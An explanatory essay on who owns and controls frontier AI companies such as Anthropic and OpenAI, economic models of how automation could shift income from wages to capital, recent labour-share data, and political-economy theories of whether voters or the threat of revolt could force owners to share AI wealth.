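# Who should own and direct advanced AI, and the conflict over taxing the wealth it creates

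## Who owns and directs advanced AI today

Most advanced AI is privately owned. A few companies, the best known of them American, build the most capable systems. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's SpaceX took over his AI developer xAI in February 2026. Customers pay to use these systems, and shareholders own whatever is left after the companies pay for staff, chips and electricity.

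For now this is an ordinary fact about one industry, but it would matter far more if AI became able to do virtually all the work that people can do, which is what artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means. A large part of a country's income could then come as profit on machines instead of wages, and share ownership would largely determine who received it. People who expect something like this disagree about how to share the money and, separately, about who should decide what the machines do.

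### Income, votes and the power to move

An owner of an AI system may have the income it earns, a vote on what the company does with it, the power to sell it or move it (for instance, to another country), or some combination of these.

Different people can hold the rights to profit from an AI service, to direct it, and to block the sale or move of its machines. Suppose a woman dies and leaves behind a small data centre that runs an AI bookkeeping service. She left all the profit to her daughter and named her own brother as trustee, and he alone decides which customers to take and what the service will do for them. A bank lent her the money for the machines, and the loan contract forbids anyone to sell them or ship them abroad without the bank's consent.

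A government that wants money for schools has to tax the daughter's income. If it objects to what the service does, it has to deal with the brother, because taxing half of the daughter's profit would not change his decisions. The bank starts to matter once a tax or rule is heavy enough that someone considers leaving.

Equity means shares in a company, which carry a claim on its profits and often a vote on its decisions. A dividend is profit that the company pays to shareholders in cash, though shareholders can also gain from a rise in the share price. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of productive assets rather than to workers as wages. It may rise if machines take over work that people used to do.

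Economic rent is income above the minimum an owner would accept to supply an asset. If a company would be willing to make something for $60 but can charge $100 because nobody else makes it, $40 of the price is rent.

Redistribution means taxing income or wealth and giving the money to others. Predistribution means spreading ownership so that income is less unequal before it is taxed. For example, taxing AI profits to fund a monthly cheque is redistribution, while giving every newborn AI shares is predistribution.

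### Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its main holders and their rights, so Anthropic is now an unusually well-documented case of the split. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company set out five classes of common stock:

- Class A is the kind the public can buy. It carries a claim on profits and one vote per share.
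- Class N carries the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. The holders are mainly what Anthropic calls strategic business partners.
- Class F is a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company of their own. It has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and no claim on profits.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Class T has no claim on profits either.
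- Class E goes to employees other than the founders. They can vote it on a few limited matters, and it too earns nothing.

So some holders have only income rights and others only voting rights. Founders elsewhere have kept control by similar means. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the structure with those used by Zuckerberg, Musk and the New York Times. Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares. Founders usually get ordinary shares with extra votes. Anthropic instead put its founders' votes into a share with no economic rights, so they could apparently sell much of their equity and still win shareholder votes.

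Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 on 18 November. After the banks running the sale exercised their option on extra shares, buyers had paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion Class A shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Google and six other chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock at the same price. Without the extra shares, the offering raised $81.3 billion, more than the previous record of $75 billion, which SpaceX set in the summer.

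The table shows the main stakes. The figures for Amazon and Google come from Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026), and the founders' combined share comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The public's percentage is calculated from the number of shares sold.

| Holder | Share of equity | Value at $83 a share | Say over the company |
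| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 14.6% | $161 billion | No vote |
| Google | 13.4% | $147 billion | No vote |
| Seven founders together | 12.6% | $139 billion | 50.1% of general stockholder votes |
| Buyers in the public offering | About 8% | $93.5 billion | One vote per share |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Elects most of the board |

That leaves about half of the equity for employees, private funds and everyone else. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that the listing made thousands of employees very rich, and that each founder held about $20 billion of stock the day after. Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors (funds that buy into young private companies), and none owns more than 5%. The investment firm Iconiq has invested more than $6 billion since 2025 and holds a stake worth more than $26 billion.

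Foreign states also own part of Anthropic. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led a $30 billion funding round for the company in February 2026. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The percentages in the table imply that the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, yet many reports put it at $1.5 trillion. The higher number must include shares that do not exist yet. Amazon, for example, holds notes (loans that can turn into stock) that would add about 1.5 billion shares and raise its stake to 23.6%, though a cap prevents full conversion for now. Employees' stock awards probably explain much of the remaining gap. The share price is also volatile. EconoTimes reported that the shares rose from roughly $82 to above $110 in the week to 1 December, which would have added more than $50 billion to the value of Amazon's stake.

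Amazon cannot vote its 1.94 billion Class N shares, but it can sell them to somebody who can, because Class N stock generally becomes Class A when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. That buyer would still have fewer votes than the founders' single share carries.

Selling shares does not move the computers Anthropic uses, though, and the company rents much of its computing capacity from the firms that hold its non-voting stock. According to Lichtenberg's account of the prospectus, it has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google up to July 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon up to April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies might put their own needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.

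The cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers and keep a fee. These sales brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. When a business uses Claude through Amazon, Amazon can earn a fee on the sale, a payment for the chips, and a gain on its shares if Anthropic does well.

A company in that position has influence without any vote. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, had argued in March that the large technology companies avoid controlling stakes only because control would raise red flags. That is a guess about their motives. The non-voting stock is consistent with it, but would also be consistent with founders not wanting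 to give up votes.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI is still private, and its figures are less current. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that when the company reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, held 26% of the equity and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them hold the same type of stock, but only the Foundation appoints the directors, and it can replace them at any time.

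Those percentages are out of date, because each sale of new shares reduces the stake of every holder who does not buy more. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others. The Japanese investment group SoftBank invested another $30 billion in three instalments between April and October. That brought its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

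*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a further round in November, which could reach $20 billion in all. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, SoftBank's stake would be worth about $160 billion. The Foundation's shares and its rights to receive more were together worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026). They are probably worth much more now.

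The public cannot yet buy OpenAI shares on an exchange. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* noted that its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. The company plans one for 2027.

SpaceX went public in June 2026 with a class of shares that gives Musk extra votes. Its AI business is in the same company as its rockets and satellites, much as Google's is with search advertising. Investors cannot buy shares in the AI business alone, and a government that wanted to tax only the AI profits of such a company would first have to calculate them separately.

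Very little of this wealth has come from dividends. OpenAI made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and, by EconoTimes' comparison, lost about one twenty-fourth as much as OpenAI, though the two companies use different accounting methods. Amazon and Google have together invested about $51 billion in Anthropic and have a paper gain of roughly $260 billion. The owners' gains so far come mostly from higher share prices, which reflect other investors' bets on future income. This will matter for taxes, because an ordinary income tax does not apply to gains on shares that haven't been sold.

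### Who holds the shares behind the companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, are publicly traded. Anyone with retirement savings in an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a given list, probably owns a small part of Anthropic and OpenAI through them. Ownership of AI therefore extends beyond founders and venture funds.

Stock ownership in the United States is concentrated, however. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of households hold about 93% of the shares and mutual funds that households own, and the poorer half hold about 1%. These figures exclude money in workplace pension plans, which is somewhat more evenly spread. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, about 58% of families owned some stock, counting retirement accounts.

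If AI companies paid $1,000 in dividends to American households, and households held AI shares in the same proportions as shares in general, the top tenth would receive $930, the next 40% would receive $60, and the bottom half would receive $10. An average household in the top tenth would get more than 400 times as much as an average household in the bottom half. Actual ownership of AI companies is probably more concentrated, since founders, early employees and private funds hold so much of Anthropic and OpenAI directly.

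Unequal shareholding is nothing new, and most people have lived with it because most of their income comes from work, or from public programmes that taxes on work help to fund. The central worry about advanced AI is that this could stop being true, in three steps:

1. Machines do more and more of the valuable work, so income moves from workers to owners.
2. The owners refuse to share it.
3. Everyone else can no longer make them share it, because the owners and the government no longer need their labour.

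The worry depends on all three steps. If wages hold up, there is much less to redistribute. If owners share willingly, or voters can still compel them to, ordinary politics can deal with a high capital share. The steps therefore have to be tested in turn, and the first is mostly an economic question about the conditions under which automation would move income from workers to owners.

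## How automation could move income from workers to owners

A new machine can make a worker more productive and so raise their pay, or it can do the worker's job. To work out how each case affects the split between wages and profit, economists usually start from a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make with given amounts of capital and labour.

### The formula behind the capital share

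One widely used production function is

Y = [aK^r + (1-a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software) and L is labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. The number r sets the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1-r), which measures how easily machines can replace workers. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using about 20% more equipment per worker, s is about 2. If they use about 5% more, s is about 0.5.

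Suppose firms compete, so that they pay for each machine and each hour of work what the last one adds to output. Differentiating the formula gives what one more unit of capital adds:

dY/dK = aK^(r-1) × Y^(1-r)

Multiplying this by K gives the total income of capital, and dividing by Y gives the capital share:

capital share = aK^r / [aK^r + (1-a)L^r]

The ratio of capital income to wages is a/(1-a) × (K/L)^r. If s is below 1, r is negative and the capital share falls as capital per worker grows, because the return on each machine drops faster than the number of machines rises. If s is above 1, r is positive and the share rises. If s is exactly 1, the share stays the same.

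If owners receive a third of an economy's income, the ratio of capital income to wages is 0.5. When capital per worker increases tenfold, that ratio is multiplied by 10^r, where r = 1 − 1/s and s is the constant elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. With s = 0.5, r is −1 and the ratio falls to 0.05. With s = 2, r is 0.5 and the ratio rises to about 1.58.

| After capital per worker rises tenfold | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
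| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital share (33% at the start) | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| Output per worker | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 3.0 times |
| Return on each unit of capital | 0.02 times | 0.22 times | 0.54 times |
| Wage | 2.0 times | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |

Wages rise in every column, including the one where the labour share collapses, so a falling labour share need not mean falling pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

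Pay can fall, though, if automation raises a, the weight of capital in the formula. This happens when a machine takes over a task that only people could do before. In the example, if a rose from one third to one half before any new capital arrived, output would stay the same and wages would fall by a quarter.

The timescale also depends on how fast capital grows. Capital per worker takes about 116 years to rise tenfold at 2% annual growth, and about 24 years at 10%.

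### Why workers shared in past growth

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing until a war or heavy taxation interrupts it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Many economists objected that this requires capital to substitute easily for labor (an elasticity of substitution above 1). In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepted the objection for the past but argued that AI would probably make Piketty right about the future.

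Their account of the past starts with hammers. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each one earns less, and the workers who can use them become more valuable. Accumulation by the rich therefore raised wages and held down the capital share. They give several kinds of evidence that labour really was the bottleneck:

- A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, covering 1961 to 2017, found that capital does not easily replace labour, a result that is very robust at least for the United States.
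- Among countries using the most advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.
- Inventors mostly try to save labour. That makes sense if labour is scarce, and much less sense if machines could do the same work.
- Growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. If machines could already multiply without workers, better technology would have made growth accelerate.

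Piketty's contrary evidence was that capital's share of income dipped in Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was unusually scarce. Trammell and Patel argue that the dip may have had other causes, such as heavy regulation of capital in those years.

Full automation would remove the bottleneck of human labour. If robots can build, run and repair other robots, an extra robot doesn't need an extra worker. The return on each extra robot then falls slowly, and the owners' share of income climbs towards 100%.

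The historical estimates describe machines that needed people to operate them, so they can't establish whether this will happen. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel stated the premise behind the forecast, which is that technology could automate every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital would be abundant. People might still work, even for very high wages, but production would no longer depend on them.

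### How unequal ownership could become more unequal

A high capital share would matter less if everyone owned similar amounts of capital. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest figure on record for income within a country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

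If all Americans held their wealth in the same index fund and all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect a larger rise, because the poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or chips. Company shares would gain more from automation than housing would, and the richest 1% of households own 54% of the public shares that households hold.

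These figures are rough. The essay first gave 0.83 for wealth, but Trammell replaced it after the bank UBS took the source report offline. The coefficient for shares is the essay's own calculation from four broad groups of households. In a newer Federal Reserve survey, described in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), households between the middle and the top tenth of the wealth distribution hold 17% of public shares by value, compared with 6% in the essay. Using the newer figure would probably lower the coefficient for shares somewhat, but it would still be far above the one for income.

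The gap could then widen through saving. Suppose two families have no wages and each own $100,000 of capital that earns 10% a year. One reinvests all its income, while the other spends half. After 50 years the first has about $11.7 million and the second about $1.1 million. Today the second family could catch up by earning more at work, and the first family's saving would push up wages and push down returns. With full automation, neither would do much to narrow the gap.

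Differences in returns compound in the same way. A third family that reinvests everything but earns only 7% would end up with $2.9 million. Rich investors can often earn higher returns than poor ones because they can pay for advice and buy into young companies before the public can. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, according to Trammell and Patel. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of assets that outsiders find hard to value, such as unpublished technology.

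SpaceX and Anthropic listed on the stock market after the essay appeared, but this only partly helps small savers, because founders, staff and private investors had already made large gains.

New fortunes currently disrupt this pattern because founders are often not the heirs of the previous generation's rich. If AI systems start the companies, founders' gains go to whoever owns the AI, and inheritance matters more. Young people without rich parents could no longer build wealth by saving from their wages, and poor countries would lose the underused labour that has let them catch up. AI might narrow the gap in returns by making it cheaper to pool small savings or to value private companies, but Trammell and Patel think the gap is unlikely to disappear.

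All of this assumes that people still own the capital. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi agrees that extreme inequality follows from the essay's premises, but he disputes its unstated assumptions that humans keep most of the capital, that they still make the investment decisions, and that property claims survive at any scale. AI systems allowed to own property might well out-invest every human family. If one of those assumptions fails, inequality among humans may not be the main problem.

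### Would the workers' share fall to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could make machines a much better substitute for workers, and that capital's share of income could then rise a long way. But he argues that the share can rise without reaching 100%, and that it might go from 30% to 70% and stop.

He describes two ways capital's share could reach 100%. In the first, capital substitutes perfectly for labour (s is infinite), and people no longer have a comparative advantage in any task. In the second, workers keep some value, but capital grows without limit. In the formula above, even perfect substitution is not enough unless capital also grows, because each worker would still add a fixed amount to output. The labour share would reach zero only as the number of machines grew.

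So the dispute is largely about whether capital would keep growing. People build more of it only while the return covers depreciation (the value that machines lose each year) and pays savers for waiting. Albrecht suggests 3–5% a year for waiting. Depreciation could be very high for AI, because a chip loses value when a better one comes out, even if it still works. With 30% depreciation and 3% for waiting, a machine would have to earn 33% a year to be worth building. For capital to grow forever, returns have to stay above that rate no matter how many machines already exist.

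This requirement is demanding, as an example using the production function shows. Suppose s is 2, owners start with a third of income, and returns just cover the hurdle. AI then multiplies the output of any combination of machines and workers, and owners build more machines until the return falls back to the hurdle.

| AI multiplies output by | Capital per worker stops growing at | Final capital share | Final wage |
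| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16 times its starting level | 67% | 4 times its starting level |
| 2.5 | 100 times | 83% | 10 times |
| 3 or more | It never stops | Approaches 100% | Grows without limit |

The first two rows show Albrecht's middle scenario, and the last shows the world Trammell and Patel describe. In this example, the threshold is a threefold increase in output, and faster obsolescence would raise it. If the hurdle rose from 11% to 33%, AI would have to multiply output by 9. Cheaper machines would lower the threshold, and Albrecht grants that robots building robots could make machines cheaper. A shortage of land or energy could stop accumulation in any of these cases.

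Albrecht calls the zero-labour outcome a knife-edge, which seems too strong, at least in this model. Reaching the threshold takes a large change, but every value beyond it produces that outcome. His objection that the essay skips over the transition, when labour still earns a substantial part of income, is stronger. He also argues that taxing capital would lower wages during that period, but whether it would depends on how easily capital can escape the tax.

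Zvi replies that it makes no sense to ask how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it has already done so completely. That is a fair point about the endpoint, but Albrecht is mostly asking how an economy would get there and whether it might stop on the way. Even if the shift stopped at 70% or 80%, wages would be a much smaller part of national income than at any time in modern records, although in the example above they would buy far more than they do now.

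### Work that people want from other people

Even if machines could do every job, customers might prefer a human for some of them. In *AI and the Human Condition* (Stratechery, January 2026), Ben Thompson replied to Trammell and Patel that "humans want humans". He expects listeners to prefer human podcasters, and art to gain value because a person made it. Courtship and status could support an economy of their own, since robot-made commodity goods would not impress anybody.

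Thompson also points to farming. About 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810, and about 1% did two centuries later. Machines replaced the farm workers, but people found new and better-paid work that nobody in 1810 could have predicted.

The farming precedent is weaker here because former farm workers moved into jobs that the machines of the time couldn't do, whereas the premise now is that machines can also do the new jobs. Comparative advantage (the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything) doesn't guarantee a decent wage either. There may always be something worth paying a person to do, but Zvi quotes the programmer Paul Crowley asking why anyone would hire him if a model did the same work for less than he needs to eat.

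Customers' preference for work done by people is harder to dismiss, because a better robot doesn't remove it. Trammell and Patel answer that full automation, in the sense that matters for income, can leave some jobs to people. It only requires that each job have a machine-made alternative that customers consider a reasonable substitute, so that spending doesn't shift rapidly to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful.

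This again depends on an elasticity of substitution, this time between two kinds of purchase. Suppose a household spends $900 on machine-made goods and $100 on live performances, and the machine-made goods fall to a tenth of their price. If the household buys somewhat more of them and spends most of the savings on concerts, human performers could end up with most of its budget. If it spends the savings on bigger houses and more gadgets, performers get little. Economists call the first pattern the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, and it has helped to keep up labour's share of income in the past.

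However, much of the money might never reach consumers. In a reply that Zvi quotes, Patel wrote, "I don't see why sports and restaurants would bottleneck the Dyson sphere". (A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical shell of solar collectors around a star.) Owners could keep investing in machines built by other machines, with no human work involved. If they invested 60% of national income this way, human services could earn at most 40%, even if people bought nothing else. In Trammell and Patel's model, the families that save the most come to own the most.

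The demand for human work that Thompson describes would therefore probably keep wages above some minimum, but that minimum depends on tastes and on how much owners spend, and nobody knows what either would be in such a world. Even if robots could give everyone everything, who owned them would matter to people with no capital and no wages, because those people could not buy even cheap goods and would need somebody to provide them. Thompson doubts that ownership would matter in that case.

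### What has happened to wages and jobs so far

American workers received 53.0% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Many reports give a lower figure of 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, but that appears to predate a data revision.

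Not all of the other 47% is profit. If it were, and the worked example started with a capital share of 47% instead of a third, a tenfold rise in capital per worker would lower that share to 8% with s = 0.5 and raise it to 74% with s = 2.

Pay has kept rising, but more slowly than output. In the year to the third quarter, output per hour grew by 2.1%, while hourly compensation grew by 1.0% after inflation.

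Goldman Sachs estimates that about 40% of the 7.5-percentage-point fall in the labour share since the 1990s comes from how statisticians measure income (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*). Many business owners now report as profit what they would once have taken as salary. The official figures count pay in shares only when employees receive or exercise them, not when the company grants them. Computers and software also wear out quickly, so more of output goes on replacing them, which lowers the measured labour share without making owners richer.

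In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein discusses research that attributes about a third of the decline in workers' share of income to the relabelling of salaries as other kinds of income alone.

Depreciation will probably distort the measured labour share more as AI spreads. A data centre owner who earns 35% a year on chips that lose 30% of their value keeps only 5%, but the full 35% counts as capital income and lowers the labour share. The labour share after depreciation would be a better measure.

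Goldman attributes the remaining 4.5 points mostly to higher markups (the gap between prices and costs), automation and weaker bargaining power for workers. Markups matter because the production function assumes competition. A company with a monopoly can take more of the economy's income even if s is low and no machine has replaced a worker.

The decline is also older than the AI boom. The share began to fall around 2001, levelled off in the 2010s, and fell again after the pandemic. By the time of a 2026 post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, it was 1.6 points below its earlier level. The post found that the recent fall resembles earlier ones in how it follows the business cycle and in how much of it comes from shifts between parts of the economy. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting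 firm EY-Parthenon, says the economy's surprising productivity gains so far also predate AI.

Technology in general may still be partly responsible. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) compared industries and found that technological change explains some of the recent fall in labor's share of income. It found less evidence for a separate rise in market power, which fits poorly with Goldman's emphasis on markups, though Goldman studied a longer period. Technology could also give some firms their market power.

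Some evidence from Europe points to AI more directly. Kaye's *AI innovation linked to a shrinking share of income for European workers* describes research by Klaus Prettner and colleagues in Vienna, who found that wages and employment grew more slowly in regions with more AI innovation, especially in medium- and high-skill work. Naked Capitalism's *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* (2026), which discusses regional evidence of this kind, adds that labour productivity did not rise in proportion. But regions that develop a lot of AI differ from others in many ways, and they aren't necessarily where employers use it most.

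AI could reduce workers' share of income before it replaces many of them. Krugman argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) that spending on data centres is displacing spending on houses and factories, which employ far more people for the same amount of capital. He expects wages to grow more slowly and thinks real wages could conceivably fall, but he considers mass unemployment unlikely.

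The data show small effects on jobs so far, mostly for people starting out. *AI Productivity and Labor* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), a survey of the research, found that AI cut the time needed for many tasks by between 15% and more than 50%. It also found limited disruption across the whole labour market up to 2025, concentrated in entry-level jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (July 2026), Federal Reserve governor Barr also saw little evidence of job losses across the economy, but some evidence that young people were finding it harder to get started in certain kinds of work.

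The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which tracked employment through mid-2026, finds that it is flat or rising in occupations where people use AI more to complement workers, particularly among experienced workers. These patterns are descriptive, and other forces may explain part of them.

None of this measures s for AI systems that can do whole jobs. A high s would reduce labour's share of income, but so would monopoly pricing or weaker unions. Trammell and Patel's model also implies that growth should speed up as machines replace workers, but American productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947. The economy does not yet look like the one they describe, which is consistent with their argument because it concerns machines that can operate without workers.

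Wages may also be a poor early warning of this shift. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the labor market has so far adjusted to AI mainly through employment and much less through base pay. Average pay could therefore hold steady for some time while the number of people with jobs falls.

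## Why owners might be able to refuse redistribution

In a democracy, voters should in principle offset a rise in capital's share of income by taxing owners, because most voters would gain. Whether they could make owners pay depends on how much power people keep once their labour is worth little. Economists have long modelled two sources of that power, the vote and the threat of revolt. Several recent writers on AI argue that automation could weaken both.

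### How much tax voters would choose

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, worked out what tax rate a majority would pick if voters understood the consequences. In their model, everyone pays the same fraction of their income, and the government divides the revenue equally. People with below-average incomes get back more than they pay, so they want some tax. But taxes also make people work less, which leaves less to share, so even poor voters prefer a rate below 100%.

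The richer a voter is, the lower the tax rate they prefer. Majority rule therefore produces the rate preferred by the median voter, who earns more than half the population and less than the other half.

A simplified version gives an exact rate. Suppose a tax at rate t wastes t²/2 of average income, so that the waste grows faster than the tax. If the median voter earns y and the average income is M, the voter ends up with

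(1 - t)y + (t - t²/2)M

A voter with the median income y ends up with the most money when the tax rate is t = 1 - y/M, where M is the average income. If the average is $100,000 and the median is $60,000, the voter chooses a tax of 40% and ends up with $68,000. If automation lowered the median to $20,000 and left the average unchanged, the voter would choose 80% and end up with $52,000, so voting would make up for most of the lost income.

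In Meltzer and Richard's original model, a median voter who doesn't work picks the tax rate that raises the most revenue. That could describe the typical voter in a fully automated economy. However, the model includes wages but not capital, so applying it to the owners of machines goes beyond what Meltzer and Richard showed.

### What happened when inequality rose

*Testing Theories of Redistribution* (Huber, Machtei and Stephens, 2023) measured how far taxes and benefits reduced inequality among working-age households in rich democracies between 1969 and 2019. A larger gap between average and median income was associated with less redistribution, the opposite of what the Meltzer-Richard model predicts. The revised study, *Goodbye to Meltzer-Richard*, found the same pattern in 589 country-years from 1963 to 2019.

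The model assumes that everybody votes and that redistribution is the only issue. In practice poorer people are less likely to vote, and religion or ethnicity can divide people whose economic interests are the same. Huber and colleagues favour a different theory, in which unequal incomes bring unequal political power unless unions and left-wing parties organise people with low incomes. They found that the generosity of social policy depended strongly on which parties governed. Their theory is discouraging for redistribution under advanced AI, since unions would lose much of their leverage if employers could replace workers with machines.

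The source of inequality may also matter. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, studied 15 developed countries from 1960 to 2007. They found that higher wage inequality was associated with bigger government, as Meltzer and Richard expected, but higher inequality in income from capital was associated with smaller government. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies) in capital income inequality was associated with a fall in government spending of about 2.6% of GDP.

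One explanation is that governments find capital hard to tax. In a model where voters can tax only wages, people who receive more income from capital choose to work less. The rich then have less taxable income, so the majority gains less from a high tax rate and votes for a lower one.

This result is probably the closest of these to the AI case, but it relies on an indirect measure of capital income. Few countries publish good data on capital income, so the study used the share of all income going to the richest 1%, which includes very high salaries. The explanation also fails under full automation, because a tax on wages would then raise almost nothing and voters would have to tax capital or go without the revenue.

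### Sharing out of fear

People without a vote have sometimes won redistribution too. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argued that nineteenth-century elites gave ordinary people the vote to prevent revolution. Acemoglu (2026) sets out the model behind this argument in his MIT lectures, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*.

In the model, a rich minority holds power and a poorer majority can revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys part of the economy, and the majority shares what is left. If the rich receive a share R of income and a revolt destroys a share D of output, the majority gets 1 - R without a revolt and 1 - D after one. The majority therefore gains from a revolt when R is larger than D.

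Take a society of 100 people with an average income of $100,000, where ten people are rich:

| | Share going to the rich (R) | Share revolt destroys (D) | Income of each other person | Their income after a revolt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before automation | 40% | 60% | $67,000 | $44,000 |
| Machines replace most workers | 80% | 60% | $22,000 | $44,000 |
| Revolt also becomes more costly | 80% | 90% | $22,000 | $11,000 |

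In the first row, nobody has a reason to revolt. In the second, automation gives people a reason, so the rich have to share their wealth or risk losing everything. In the third, the threat of revolt is gone, although people are just as poor as in the second.

D could rise because automated police and drones could make a revolt far more destructive. Owners might also be able to lock their machines remotely, so that people who seized a data centre could not use it. In an ordinary industrial economy, by contrast, the same workers can usually restart the factories after a revolution.

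Automation could also lower D, because engineers might flee a revolution but captured robots would stay, and they might keep working for whoever had the passwords. The model doesn't show which effect would be larger. It also leaves out the risk of being killed, which may deter people who live comfortably from revolting even if they would gain on average.

The rich can also pay for repression. Suppose the majority in this example had the vote and chose the tax rate given by the formula above. Democracy would cost the rich 26% of their income before automation and 72% after it, so automation would make them willing to spend far more to prevent it. Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges only at moderate levels of inequality, because the majority has no reason to revolt when inequality is low and the rich prefer repression when it is high. If AI made repression cheaper, the rich would choose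 it at lower levels of inequality too.

History gives the theory some support, since most countries that became democratic in nineteenth-century Europe and twentieth-century Latin America did so amid unrest. A rival theory is that elites extended the vote because they profited from an educated workforce. That would be no more reassuring here, because it also depends on owners needing workers.

### Why a promise to share is weak

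The rich might respond to the threat of revolt by promising generous payments forever. But people can rarely organise a revolt, and once the danger has passed, the rich have no reason to keep paying. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise that would help both sides fails because one side will later want to break it.

In the second row of the table, a permanent tax of 78% would give each person outside the rich minority about $52,000 a year, compared with $44,000 after a revolt. But suppose these people can threaten revolt only one year in ten, and they expect the rich to pay the tax only in those years. If they also value each year's income 5% less than the previous year's, a promise of the permanent tax is worth about as much to them as $27,000 a year. So they revolt, and both sides end up worse off than under the permanent tax.

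Giving people the vote can solve this problem, because they keep it after the protests end. The rich might also keep paying in quiet years to avoid provoking another revolt. Acemoglu shows that this lets the rich credibly promise more, but only up to a limit.

AI could make the problem worse by making revolt impossible rather than rare. The rich would then never need to pay to prevent one. A law passed today that promised everyone a share of AI profits would last only as long as people could defend it by means other than revolt.

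The right to vote may not be enough to secure redistribution. In another model in the same lectures, the rich spend money on political influence, for example through lobbying. When democracy strengthens ordinary citizens, the rich spend just enough more to cancel the advantage, and economic policy is as likely to favour them as before. They spend more when more money is at stake. They are also more effective when there are few of them, because each one receives a larger share of the benefit and is less tempted to leave the spending to others. The owners of AI could easily be few and have a lot of money at stake.

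Democracy does change policy in the model if money buys less influence in a democracy than under a dictatorship. Research that Acemoglu cites finds that democracies collect more tax than other countries, but democracy seems to have little or no effect on inequality.

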